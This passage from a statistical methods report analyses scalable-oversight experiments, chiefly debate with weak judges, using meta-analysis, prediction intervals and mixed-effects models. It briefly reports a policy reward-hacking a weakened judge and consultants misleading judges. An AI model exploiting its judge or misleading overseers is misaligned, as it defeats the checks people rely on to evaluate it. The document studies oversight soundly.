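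Because τ is larger than every standard error in the table, differences in precision now affect the weights much less. The gpt-oss pair has 23% of the weight and the Claude pair, the least precise, has 16%. The average is 8.2 points, slightly below the plain mean because the Gemini and Claude pairs, which have large lifts, still have less weight than the others. Its standard error is 1/√Σwᵢ*, or 3.39, so the interval is 8.2 ± 1.96 × 3.39, or 1.6 to 14.8.

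The plain mean and the random-effects average estimate nearly the same thing, the typical benefit of debate across pairs like these. Their standard errors are also nearly equal, at 3.44 and 3.39. One interval includes zero and the other doesn't, mainly because the first uses a multiplier of 2.776 and the second uses 1.96.

### Why 1.96 is too small for five pairs

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is right when the standard error is known. With five pairs, researchers have to estimate the spread from five numbers. If the effects are normally distributed, a sample of five has a standard deviation below the true value 59% of the time, and below half the true value 9% of the time. When the sample's spread is too small, the interval is too short, and researchers can't tell this from the data.

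Student's t distribution allows for this. Five values leave four independent deviations from their mean, so there are four degrees of freedom, and the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.776. Using 1.96 with the plain mean of five values would produce an interval that misses the true average about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

Simulations of full meta-analyses give similar results. In *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) simulated sets of trials in which the true average effect was zero, so a significant effect should have appeared in only 5% of cases. With five trials of equal size whose true effects differed, the DerSimonian-Laird method found one in 5.7% to 12.7% of cases, depending on how much the effects differed. With a mixture of large and small trials, the rate reached 14.7%.

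IntHout and colleagues recommend a correction developed independently by two pairs of statisticians, Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp, and Kurex Sidik and Jeffrey Jonkman. The correction keeps the random-effects average but makes two changes to its interval. It replaces 1.96 with the t multiplier, and it estimates the variance of the average from how far the results actually lie from it:

variance = Σwᵢ*(yᵢ − average)² / ((k − 1)Σwᵢ*)

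For the debate results, the correction raises the variance from 11.5 to 12.1. The standard error rises only from 3.39 to 3.47, so most of the change in the interval comes from the t multiplier. The interval becomes −1.4 to 17.9, and the p-value rises from about 0.015 to 0.08.

In simulations by IntHout and colleagues, the corrected method had false-positive rates of 4.7% to 5.5% for five trials of equal size, but up to 9.9% when one trial was ten times as large as the others. When they applied the correction to 689 medical meta-analyses, a quarter of the results that had been significant no longer were. One of their examples, on zinc for the common cold, resembles the debate data and also has five studies, and the correction raised its p-value from 0.04 to 0.16.

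The corrected variance can also be smaller than the original if the results happen to agree unusually well. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, recommend using a modified version that never reduces the variance, especially when there are few studies with unequal standard errors. For the debate results, the two versions give the same answer because the correction increased the variance.

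With fewer than five pairs, a supporter of debate could fairly object that the correction is too cautious. With two studies, the t multiplier is 12.71. Deeks and colleagues give an example in which all three studies indicate a benefit, but the corrected interval still includes large harms. They think the normal interval may be preferable in such cases, although it is probably too narrow. With five studies and clear differences between them, they favor the correction. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, advise reporting the conventional results alongside the corrected ones, so that readers can see how much the choice of method matters.

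Still, 0.05 is not a meaningful boundary for the debate results. Elasky and colleagues also published lifts in ordinary accuracy of 7.6, 10.8, 10.9, 1.3 and 0.6 points, in the order of the table. Their mean is 6.2, and the t interval runs from 0.01 to 12.5. The average is just significant, though rounding in the published figures could have tipped it either way. With balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions, the mean is 8.4 and the interval is −0.9 to 17.7. All three measures suggest that debate probably helps on average, but five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

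### What a sixth pair might show

An engineer who wants to use debate with a new pair needs a forecast for that pair, and the average may be a poor one. None of the five lifts is between 1.4 and 14.0, so averages of 8 or 9 points don't resemble any of them.

*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* explains that the confidence interval describes how precisely researchers know the mean effect, not how much effects vary. With hundreds of pairs, the interval would become very narrow even if debate harmed a third of them.

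A prediction interval covers two sources of uncertainty about a new pair. Its effect will differ from the true average, and researchers don't know the true average exactly. For the plain mean, the two variances are s² and s²/k, where s is the standard deviation of the measured lifts. The interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

or 9.0 ± 2.776 × 7.70 × 1.095, which runs from about −14 to 32 points. Because s includes measurement noise, this is a forecast of the lift that a similar experiment on a new pair would measure. The same calculation gives roughly a 17% chance that the measured lift would be negative.

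The random-effects version uses the estimated spread and the standard error of the average:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Statisticians disagree about the multiplier. Deeks and colleagues use k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives −13 to 30 with the corrected standard error. The original proposal uses k − 2, which gives −16 to 33 with the uncorrected standard error. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this proposal as an ad hoc adjustment. A normal multiplier with the uncorrected standard error would give −7 to 23, which has the same fault as the normal confidence interval.

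All these versions assume that true effects follow a normal distribution. Five results are too few to test that assumption, and three lifts around 15 with two near zero could just as well come from two distinct kinds of pair. The upper limits also don't account for the maximum score of 100. The gpt-oss judge scored 77.7 under consultancy, so debate could not have added more than 22.3 points.

A 95% prediction interval does not necessarily contain 95% of future effects. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of meta-analyses and checked how much of the true distribution each interval covered. One method, based on repeated simulation, had the right coverage on average even with three to five studies. But with five studies and large differences between them, about 60% of its intervals covered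 more than 99% of the true effects, while a few covered only 20% to 60% and brought the average down to 95%. An interval from five pairs is therefore usually too wide and occasionally much too narrow.

The width comes from having so little information about τ. If the effects are normal, the five lifts are compatible with a τ anywhere from about 4 to 22 points. With an average effect of 9 points, debate would help nearly every pair if τ were 4, but would harm about a third of them if τ were 22.

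The five calculations give these results:

| Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 4.3 | 2.7 to 5.9 | One effect shared by all pairs |
| Plain mean with t | 9.0 | −0.6 to 18.5 | Average over similar pairs, each counting equally |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 8.2 | 1.6 to 14.8 | Average over similar pairs, with τ treated as known |
| Hartung-Knapp | 8.2 | −1.4 to 17.9 | Average over similar pairs, allowing for uncertainty about τ |
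| Prediction interval | 9.0 | −14 to 32 | Measured lift for one new pair |

For a claim about debate across similar pairs, the second and fourth rows are the most defensible, and they nearly agree.

### Counting only the signs

Researchers who distrust the normal assumption could use the sign test, which counts how many pairs improved. *Operating with Data* explains that this test uses only whether each result went up or down. If debate were equally likely to help or harm a pair, the chance that five independent pairs would all improve would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A two-sided test also counts the chance that all five would get worse, so the p-value if all five improve is 2/32, or 0.0625.

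With five pairs, the lowest p-value a two-sided sign test can give is 0.0625, so the result would not be significant at the 5% level even if debate had raised every judge's score by 40 points. With six pairs the minimum is 0.031, and if one pair changes in the opposite direction from the rest, researchers need at least nine pairs to reach significance. Debate actually raised four scores and lowered one, which gives a p-value of 0.375. The decrease was only 0.2 points, for the smaller Qwen pair, and could easily have been an increase with different problems.

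The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the sizes of the differences as well as using their signs, but it has the same limit. *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction* compared models on five subsets of medical data, and because of this limit no comparison could have been significant, however consistent the results were. A t test has no such limit. It would give a tiny p-value for five pairs with lifts between 14 and 16 points, but only because it assumes that effects far outside that range are rare.

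### One pair with another judge or prompt

The lift of 14.0 for the larger Qwen pair depends on choices that its standard error doesn't reflect. When the researchers kept the transcripts and changed only the judge, from Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.5-122B, the lift fell to 3.3 points. Debate scores hardly moved, from 83.3 to 83.7, but consultancy scores rose from 69.2 to 80.5 because the stronger judge could find more of the errors without a critic.

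Changing the judge creates a new pair, so a difference of 10.7 points is unsurprising if τ is around 7. The effect of changing the prompt is more troubling, because the models stayed the same. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to work through an example before deciding. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the smaller judge did better under consultancy, and the lift fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which they now consider the more robust estimate. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the lift was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

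Changing the prompt moved the result by 6.7 points, more than three times the standard error of 1.86. That standard error accounts for the choice of problems but not the choice of prompt. Replacing 14.0 with 7.3 lowers the plain mean for the five pairs to 7.6, with an interval of −1.3 to 16.5.

With the simpler prompt, the gpt-oss pair's judge instead did worse in every format, and the lift changed from 1.4 to −1.6, which is still indistinguishable from zero. Part of the decline was due to formatting, as the share of debate verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. A prompt that suits one family of judges can therefore make another perform worse, and some of the spread between pairs may reflect how well each judge works with a particular prompt. The researchers tried the simpler prompt on only these two of the five pairs, so nobody knows how much the other three lifts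 depend on the prompt.

### Eight results from the same five pairs

In their June update, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems for three of the pairs and counted eight "pairings." The published scores imply lifts on mathematics of 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pair, 6.4 for gpt-oss and 3.4 for the smaller Qwen pair. The average across all eight results is 8.8 points, with a t interval of 3.1 to 14.4 if the results are treated as independent.

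That interval is too narrow for a claim about new pairs, because the extra three results come from models already in the sample. It is better to average each pair's results first and then analyze the five averages. This gives a mean of 10.0 and an interval of 1.7 to 18.3, with a p-value of about 0.03. The new data strengthen the case that debate helps on average, but the prediction interval still runs from about −10 to 30.

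The stronger result depends on the baseline. For the gpt-oss pair on mathematics, the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the proposed solution, 68.2 after the consultant defended it, and 74.6 after a debate. Debate did better than consultancy mainly because the consultant's arguments had misled the judge. Comparing debate with showing the judge only the solution gives a five-pair mean of 8.6 and an interval of −2.9 to 20.0.

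The mathematics results also show that a pair's effect can change with the task, which makes the original five lifts harder to compare. The Gemini and Claude pairs were tested on ARC puzzles, where the average lift was 14.9 points, and the Qwen and gpt-oss pairs were tested on code, where it was 5.1. Debate may be more useful for ARC puzzles or for Gemini and Claude models, but the data can't separate these explanations because no model was tested on both tasks. The task can't be the whole explanation, though, because the three lifts on code alone range from −0.2 to 14.0.

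The formulas above treat the five pairs as independent, but Qwen3.5-35B judges in one pair and debates in another. Correcting for this requires a statistical model with separate terms for overseers and overseen models. A crude check is to average the two Qwen pairs and analyze four families instead. This gives a mean of 9.5 points and an interval of −1.0 to 20.0, so the average doesn't look large just because the Qwen models are counted twice.

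All five pairs also consist of models from the same family. A commenter on the June update suggested that a judge from the debaters' family might follow their arguments more easily but also miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the shared errors were more likely to matter and planned to test mixed-family pairs. Until those results are available, even the prediction interval applies only to a judge and debaters from one family.

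## Hierarchical models for pairs that share a model

Two pairs with the same overseer tend to have similar effects, and so do two pairs with the same overseen model. Formulas that assume the pairs are independent ignore this and usually make the average effect look more certain than it is. Hierarchical models, also called multilevel or mixed-effects models, account for the overlap by separately estimating how much the effect varies across overseers, across overseen models and across combinations of the two.

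### The variance of an average over a grid

The true effect for a pair is, as before, the average μ plus departures o(j) for the overseer, m(k) for the overseen model and c(j,k) for their combination. Adding the noise e(j,k) from items and sampling gives the measured effect:

y(j,k) = μ + o(j) + m(k) + c(j,k) + e(j,k)

In a study with four overseers, a hierarchical model treats the four values of o as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates that distribution's variance, σ²(overseer), rather than estimating each value separately. It estimates σ²(overseen) and σ²(combination) the same way, and the three variances add up to τ².

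In a full grid of I overseers and J overseen models, the overall average contains only I overseer deviations and J overseen-model deviations, although it has IJ cells. If the deviations are independent, the variance of the estimated average is

σ²(overseer)/I + σ²(overseen)/J + σ²(combination)/(IJ) + σ²(noise)/(IJ)

where σ²(noise) is the squared standard error of one pair's effect. The last term assumes that noise is independent between pairs, which isn't quite true if they share items.

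Suppose the standard deviations are 4 points for overseers, 6 for overseen models and about 3.5 for combinations, which makes τ 8, and each pair has a standard error of 1.7. A grid of four overseers and four overseen models then gives an average with a standard error of 3.7 points. Someone who treated the 16 results as independent would calculate 2.0. Four separate pairs with no model in common would give a standard error of 4.1, so the other 12 pairs in the grid add little precision to the average, though they show where the variation comes from. Testing four overseers with a single overseen model would give a standard error of 6.6, and adding more overseers could never bring that below 6.

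Goel and colleagues' grid of four weak supervisors and three students has the same structure. Its scores are percentages of questions answered correctly. They aren't pair effects, because no baseline is subtracted, but the same arithmetic applies. Splitting the variation in the 12 published scores gives standard deviations of about 2.6 points for supervisors, 4.6 for students, and 1.4 for supervisor-student combinations and noise together. The average score of 42.2 has a standard error of 3.0, compared with 1.4 if the 12 scores were independent.

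### A model for right-or-wrong verdicts

The formulas above start from one effect per pair. Researchers who have kept every verdict can model the verdicts directly with logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a correct verdict, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. With x equal to 0 under the baseline and 1 under debate, the model for item i is

log-odds = α + a(j) + b(k) + g(j,k) + h(i) + [β + o(j) + m(k) + c(j,k) + r(i)]x

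The terms before the bracket describe accuracy under the baseline, which varies between overseers, overseen models, combinations and items. The bracket holds the effect of debate, which varies between the same four things around its average β. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model is

```
glmer(correct ~ debate
      + (1 + debate | overseer)
      + (1 + debate | overseen)
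      + (1 + debate | overseer:overseen)
      + (1 + debate | item),
      data = verdicts, family = binomial)
```

In each set of parentheses, the `1` is a random intercept, which lets baseline accuracy vary, and `debate` is a random slope, which lets the effect of debate vary. The Bayesian package brms accepts the same formula with `family = bernoulli()`. If both methods are applied to the same solution, the formula also needs `(1 | overseen:item)`, because some solutions are harder to judge than others.

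The same change in log-odds can change accuracy by different numbers of percentage points. An increase of 0.5 raises accuracy from 50% to 62%, but from 90% to only 94%. Debate could therefore change every judge's log-odds by the same amount but their accuracy by different amounts, so anyone who claims that the effect is constant has to specify the scale. In addition, the logistic model describes accuracy, not macro-F1.

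NIST, the US standards agency, compared hierarchical models of this kind with simpler calculations on real and simulated benchmark data. When well specified, the hierarchical models gave similar accuracy estimates and estimated uncertainty more efficiently. They rely on more assumptions but provide ways to check some of them.

### Partial pooling

Suppose the average effect is 5 points, τ is 8, and a new pair scores +15 on only 50 items, with a standard error of 7.3. The hierarchical estimate for that pair is a weighted average of its own result and the population average. The weight on its own result is

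τ²/(τ² + s²) = 64/(64 + 53) = 0.55

where s is the pair's standard error, so the estimate is 5 + 0.55 × 10, or about 10.5. With 1,000 items, the standard error would be 1.6, the weight 0.96 and the estimate 14.6. This is called partial pooling, because it falls between analyzing each pair alone and giving all pairs the same estimate.

In a crossed design, the estimate for a pair also draws on other results for the same overseer and the same overseen model. The hierarchical model can also predict the result for a pair that nobody has run. If the average is 5 points, the overseer's deviation is +3 and the overseen model's is −4, the prediction is 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points. The standard deviation of the prediction's error is at least σ(combination), because results from other pairs give no information about what is peculiar to this one.

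Most evidence for partial pooling comes from other comparisons with the same structure. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) studied the difference in accuracy between two classifiers on many datasets, where each dataset corresponds to a model pair. They proved that pooled estimates have a lower mean squared error than each dataset's own average, and confirmed this in experiments. They also replaced the normal distribution of true effects with Student's t, so that one unusual dataset distorts the other estimates less. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times more stable when the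 amount of data changed.

Pooling can also make an estimate worse. If most of the judges in a study are large proprietary models, pooling pulls the estimate for a 4-billion-parameter judge toward an average that may not apply to it. Researchers who expect small judges to differ from large proprietary ones should give each group its own average.

Corani and colleagues also consider the result on the next dataset, which corresponds to a new model pair. They treat differences within 1 percentage point as practically equivalent and calculate the probability that each outcome (a gain, a loss or equivalence) is the most likely one. Researchers who use this method should also report the probability of the outcome itself, because one can be 95% sure that a gain is the most likely result for the next pair when the chance of a gain is only 60%.

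### Random intercepts are not enough

The most common mistake in fitting these models is to write `(1 | overseer)` instead of `(1 + debate | overseer)`. The shorter version lets judges differ in baseline accuracy but assumes that debate changes every judge's log-odds by the same amount. A paper that uses it can accurately report "a mixed-effects model with random effects for judges" even though the analysis leaves out differences in debate's effect between judges, which is the variation that matters for a cross-model claim.

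Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, use an invented experiment on reading to explain the problem. People respond to one type of word 40 milliseconds faster on average, but one participant responds 134 milliseconds faster. A random intercept raises or lowers all of that participant's times equally, so it can't represent the extra 94 milliseconds. Barr and colleagues recommend including a random slope for any effect when each participant gives several observations under each treatment. A judge that labels hundreds of solutions both with and without debate meets that condition.

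They warn that models with only random intercepts can have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. Suppose that the invented laboratory from the start of this report tests four unrelated pairs on 1,000 items each, that τ is 8 points, and that debate has no effect on average. With random intercepts only, the standard error of the average is about 0.85 points, when it should be 4.1. The laboratory would find a significant effect about 68% of the time, instead of 5%. With 10,000 items per pair, the rate would rise to about 90%.

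Ecologists also make this mistake. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* (2018) observes that they often fit random intercepts but force the effect they are studying to be the same in every group.

The claim determines which factors need random terms. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) compared language models used for search across 30 datasets and treated the datasets as random. This suits a claim about how those particular models would perform on new datasets.

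The re-analysis in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* has random intercepts for its six models but no random slopes. In one task, a model had to repeat a word it had just been given, and producing a different word counted as an error. The instructions came either all at once or spread over four turns of a conversation. In the re-analysis, spreading them out multiplied the odds of an error by 0.17 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.23, z = −10.9). The study reports that its main conclusions "replicated" when it treated models as a random factor.

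The effect varies much more between models than that interval suggests. Spreading out the instructions cut Gemma 3 12B's error rate from 63.2% to 10.4%, but raised Gemma 3 27B's from 0% to 14.6%. The rate fell in five of the six models, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.22 in a sign test, even before accounting for four of the six being versions of Gemma 3. The sign test understates the evidence, but the z value of −10.9 is evidence only about these six models, as the paper acknowledges.

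Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that including every possible random term can make real effects harder to detect, and that researchers have to weigh false positives against this loss of power. One alternative is to keep only the terms that improve the model's fit. Barr and colleagues object that small datasets often can't reveal real variation, so a fit-based rule will drop terms that should stay. This objection is especially strong for oversight studies, because failing to detect variation among five judges is weak evidence that they respond alike. Dropping the random slope for that reason brings the false positives back.

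### What goes wrong with few models

Including the random slope doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its variance. Suppose a study has five unrelated pairs, and the true τ is as large as each pair's standard error. Maximum likelihood, the method that `glmer` uses, estimates τ as exactly zero in about 36% of such studies. Restricted maximum likelihood, the usual choice for continuous scores, does so in about 26%. When the estimate is zero, the software reports a "singular" fit, and the interval for the average is as narrow as if the researcher had left out the random slope.

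A singular fit can be harmless when there are many groups. In the study of memory errors, the estimated variance between simulated sessions was about zero in a model of how well confidence tracked accuracy. That analysis used 4,410 values, and ordinary regression gave almost the same results. With five judges, the judges may differ a lot even when the estimated variance between them is zero.

It is also hard to estimate correlations from only a few models, such as whether judges with high baseline accuracy benefit less from debate. If the full statistical model can't be fitted, Barr and colleagues suggest removing the correlation before removing the slope. In lme4, with debate coded as a number, this means replacing `(1 + debate | overseer)` with `(1 | overseer) + (0 + debate | overseer)`.

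Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, points out that with a single observation per cell, variation in slopes can't be distinguished from random error. A grid of trained pairs therefore needs repeated training runs, not just more test items.

Bayesian models avoid estimates of exactly zero by starting from a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. With few groups, the prior can determine the answer. *HiBayES* (2025), by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework and software for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. The framework can handle items grouped within benchmarks and benchmarks grouped within domains, and users can add other groupings. The paper also gives practical checks, such as running four independent sampling chains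 and confirming that they agree.

Its first example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in two domains, 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. It uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between domains in log-odds, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2. The two accuracies differ by 1.78 in log-odds, so their standard deviation is 1.26. Combining the prior with the published accuracies gives an estimated spread of about 0.35, little more than a quarter of the observed standard deviation.

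This did little harm in the example, because thousands of items determine the accuracy in each domain. But a researcher who used the same prior in a study of five judges would greatly understate how differently judges respond to debate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, in which researchers simulate data from the prior before fitting the model. In the example, the simulated accuracies would typically have differed by 3 or 4 percentage points between domains near 50% accuracy, compared with the 37 points observed.

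Another of their rules treats two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other, which is risky when data are scarce. Suppose debate's effect has an interval of 3 to 5 points for one judge and −20 to 25 for another. The rule would call the effects equivalent, although we know very little about the effect for the second judge. Corani and colleagues' approach is safer because it requires most of the probability for the difference to fall within a range chosen in advance.

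### Four ways to handle a small grid

**Priors with a sensitivity check.** A weakly informative prior rules out absurd values of τ, such as 200 points, without favoring any particular plausible value. Researchers can show how much the choice of prior matters by repeating the analysis with several priors. The table shows the results for the four invented pairs from the start of the report, which have effects of +8, +1, +15 and −4 and standard errors of about 1.7. The average effect is 5 in every row.

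| Scale of half-normal prior for τ | τ is below this value with 95% prior probability | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | 10 | −3 to 13 |
| 10 | 20 | −6 to 16 |
| 20 | 39 | −9 to 19 |

The t interval for the same four effects is −8 to 18. A researcher who reported only the first row could say that debate almost certainly does no harm on average, but that conclusion comes from the prior. Corani and colleagues ran a similar check and found that changing the upper limit of their prior for the spread by a factor of ten made no difference. Their results were somewhat sensitive to the prior for the shape of the distribution, so they let that vary too. When a study's conclusion changes from row to row, a sensitivity check can only show that the data don't settle the question.

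**Small-sample corrections.** The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger methods replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, as the Hartung-Knapp correction does for independent pairs. The multiplier depends mostly on the number of models in the role where models vary most. In Goel and colleagues' grid, that role is the student. The grid has 12 results but only three students, so the Satterthwaite calculation gives 2.9 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3.2. These corrections fail when the estimated variance is zero, because they then treat the models as identical. The standard R packages apply them only to continuous scores, so researchers with right-or-wrong verdicts have to calculate an effect for each pair first.

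**Dyadic-robust standard errors.** A dyad is a pair, such as two countries that trade with each other. Researchers who study such pairs often avoid modeling the variation and instead allow any two results that share a member to be correlated. For a plain average of N pairs, the estimated variance is

(1/N²) Σ e(p)e(q)

where e(p) is pair p's distance from the average, and the sum covers every p and q that share a model, including each pair with itself. The method needs no assumption about the distribution of effects. It also handles a model that judges in one pair and debates in another, as Qwen3.5-35B does in Elasky and colleagues' study, which separate terms for overseers and overseen models would miss.

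But it needs many models. With few, the estimate is usually too small and can be negative. If one model appears in every pair, as Claude Opus 4.5 does in Carro and colleagues' study, every pair shares a model with every other. The sum is then the square of the total of all deviations from the average. Those deviations always add up to zero, so the method gives a standard error of zero.

Researchers can instead treat the models as fixed, which limits the claim to the models they tested. They then don't have to estimate variance between models, and the analysis is valid even with two models. But it doesn't support the claim if the abstract or a reader extends it to other models.

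Applied to Goel and colleagues' 12 scores, these approaches give very different intervals around the same average of 42.2.

| Treatment of the 12 scores | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed, claim limited to these seven | 0.4 | 41.2 to 43.2 |
| Scores independent | 1.4 | 39.2 to 45.2 |
| Dyadic-robust, multiplier of 1.96 | 2.1 | 38.1 to 46.3 |
| Separate variances, Satterthwaite correction | 3.0 | 32.6 to 51.8 |

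The first and last rows are both defensible, but for different claims. The second row isn't right for either claim. The third addresses the same question as the last, but is too optimistic with only seven models.

For a claim about new models, separate variances with a correction or a range of priors are the best choice when each role has at least five or so reasonably unrelated models. With fewer, the interval will usually be too wide to be useful or will depend heavily on the prior, so reporting each pair and narrowing the claim is better. With dozens of models, dyadic-robust standard errors become attractive because their weaker assumptions then outweigh their loss of precision.

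### Thirteen judges and thirteen debaters

Few oversight studies have enough models to estimate these variances well. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* comes close. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how success at oversight changes with the general ability of both models. They list 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to a 2025 version of GPT-4o, chosen to cover most of the range of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences. They tested nearly every combination in four games, including debate. They left Gemini Pro out of the debates because the service that provided it had stopped supporting it, so the debates had 13 models from five developers and 169 possible combinations of judge and debater.

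In each debate, two debaters argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and a judge then picked the winner. There were 20 questions from each of four datasets. Engels and colleagues summarized the results with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and gave every model one score as a judge and another as a debater. The probability that a judge with score E(G) succeeds against debaters with score E(H) is

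p = 1/(1 + 10^((E(H) − E(G))/400))

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, judges' scores rose with general ability, while debaters' scores stayed flat. The pattern was similar on two other datasets, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both groups' scores were mostly flat.

These scores have no baseline subtracted, so they aren't pair effects. A more capable judge may simply know more of the answers already.

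Taking log-odds turns the Elo formula into

log-odds = (E(G) − E(H)) × ln(10)/400

which is a term for the judge minus a term for the debater. It contains no counterpart to c(j,k). If one judge's score is 100 points above another's, the formula gives it 1.78 times the odds of success against every debater, including debaters from its own family. A judge that is good at following Llama's arguments but easily misled by Gemini's can't be represented. This matters for pair effects too. A judge's accuracy without a debate doesn't depend on who would have debated, so on the log-odds scale any combination effect in the debate results carries over unchanged to the benefit of debate.

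Leaving out combinations is a reasonable first approximation, and they mattered little in Goel and colleagues' grid, but they matter a great deal in other settings. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) splits up the variance in seven models' scores on multilingual benchmarks. On reasoning tasks, combinations of model and benchmark accounted for 46.3% of the variance, more than the models' overall levels did. On tasks that tested understanding, the models' overall levels accounted for 66.7%. Uppadhyay and colleagues note that a purely additive model can't detect such combinations because it has no term for them.

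The debate grid is large enough to test the assumption. The Elo model has 25 free parameters, since adding the same number to every score changes nothing, and 169 cells would leave 144 comparisons for detecting combination effects. A researcher could start with these checks:

1. Fit the Elo model to one dataset. For each cell, divide the squared difference between observed and predicted success rates by its expected sampling variance, and add up the results. If there are no combination effects and verdicts are independent, the total should be about 144, give or take 17.
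2. Add `(1 | judge:debater)` to the equivalent logistic regression, along with a term for questions, and estimate the variance of the combinations.
3. Leave out a random tenth of the cells, refit the model, and check whether it predicts them as well as sampling noise allows.
4. Add a term for judges and debaters from the same family, and another for the 13 cells in which a model judges itself.

With 20 questions per cell and a success rate near 70%, one cell has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, or 85 Elo points. One cell therefore gives little evidence about combination effects, but all 169 together can give much more. If combination effects had a standard deviation of 87 Elo points, the total in the first check would be about 295, far above the 144 expected from chance alone. If the standard deviation were 35 points, the total would be about 168, which chance could easily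 produce. Because every cell uses the same 20 questions, simulating the expected total from a fitted model that includes question effects would be safer than relying on 144.

Engels and colleagues calculated intervals for the Elo scores by bootstrapping with 200 random seeds. A bootstrap repeats the analysis on resampled data, so the meaning of the intervals depends on what was resampled, which they don't specify. Resampling verdicts or questions shows how precisely the data determine the scores of these 13 models. To find out how much the relationship between general ability and judging skill might change with other models, one has to resample judges and debaters, keeping all of a model's results together. More seeds only make the approximation of the interval more precise, so 2,000 seeds would provide no more information about new models than 200.

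## Testing why a method works for some pairs and not others

A hierarchical model estimates how much an oversight method's effect varies between pairs, but it doesn't explain the variation. To explain it, researchers usually look for a moderator, a property of the pair that correlates with a larger or smaller effect. A moderator could reconcile studies that disagree and help predict effects for models that don't exist yet.

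Many claims about why a method works for some pairs and not others are based on very few models. Kenton and colleagues write in their abstract that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy." Their evidence comes from one policy and one judge, which they also tested with its reasoning switched off and its answers limited to fifty words. The policy did exploit the weakened judge sooner. Jiang and colleagues conclude that disagreement resolution is most effective for weaker judges, because it beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest of three judges and lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the others. All three judges read transcripts from one team of models. The researchers left out their other team because its judges didn't differ significantly in ability. They also ranked judges separately on each question set, so the "weakest" judge isn't always the same model.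 GPT-4o-mini ranks below Gemma-3-4B on two sets and above it on the third.

A moderator changes the size of a method's effect, not just the scores. If judges become less accurate as the overseen model gets stronger, but debate still helps them as much as before, then the model's strength does not moderate debate's effect. *When Order Matters* (2026), a study of speaking order in debates between weak and strong models, tests for moderation. When the strong model spoke last, each extra point of capability gap was associated with 0.90 points more influence for that model. When it spoke first, the increase was 0.39 points smaller, and only this difference is evidence that the gap moderates the effect of speaking order.

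### Why a moderator takes more pairs than an average

Suppose a researcher tests n unrelated pairs, half with a small capability gap and half with a large one, and that true effects within each half have a standard deviation of τ. If measurement noise is small, the average effect has a standard error of τ/√n. The difference between the halves compares two averages of n/2 pairs each, so its standard error is

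√(2τ²/n + 2τ²/n) = 2τ/√n

With 16 pairs and a τ of 8 points, the standard error is 2 points for the average effect and 4 for the difference. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many pairs. If the difference is only half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many.

With five pairs, fitting a straight line on one moderator leaves three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18. Adding a second moderator raises it to 4.30. With four moderators, the model would generally fit all five results perfectly, even if all four were unrelated to debate.

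### Three pairs against two

In the five-pair experiment by Elasky and colleagues, debate clearly helped three pairs and made little difference to the other two. The researchers explain the split by the critic-judge gap, which is how much better the critic is at classifying solutions as correct or incorrect than a judge who sees only the solution. They reject explanations based on the judge's raw ability or on the generator-verifier gap, which is how much better the debating model is at checking solutions than at producing them.

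The table gives these properties in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the published solve rates and verdict counts.

| Debaters / judge | Did debate help? | Judge's solve rate | Debater's lead in solve rate | Generator-verifier gap | Critic-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Yes | 65 | 9 | 16 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 13 | 50 | 28 | 16 |
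| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 29 | 32 | 18 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | No | 59 | 9 | 12 | −6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | No | 52 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

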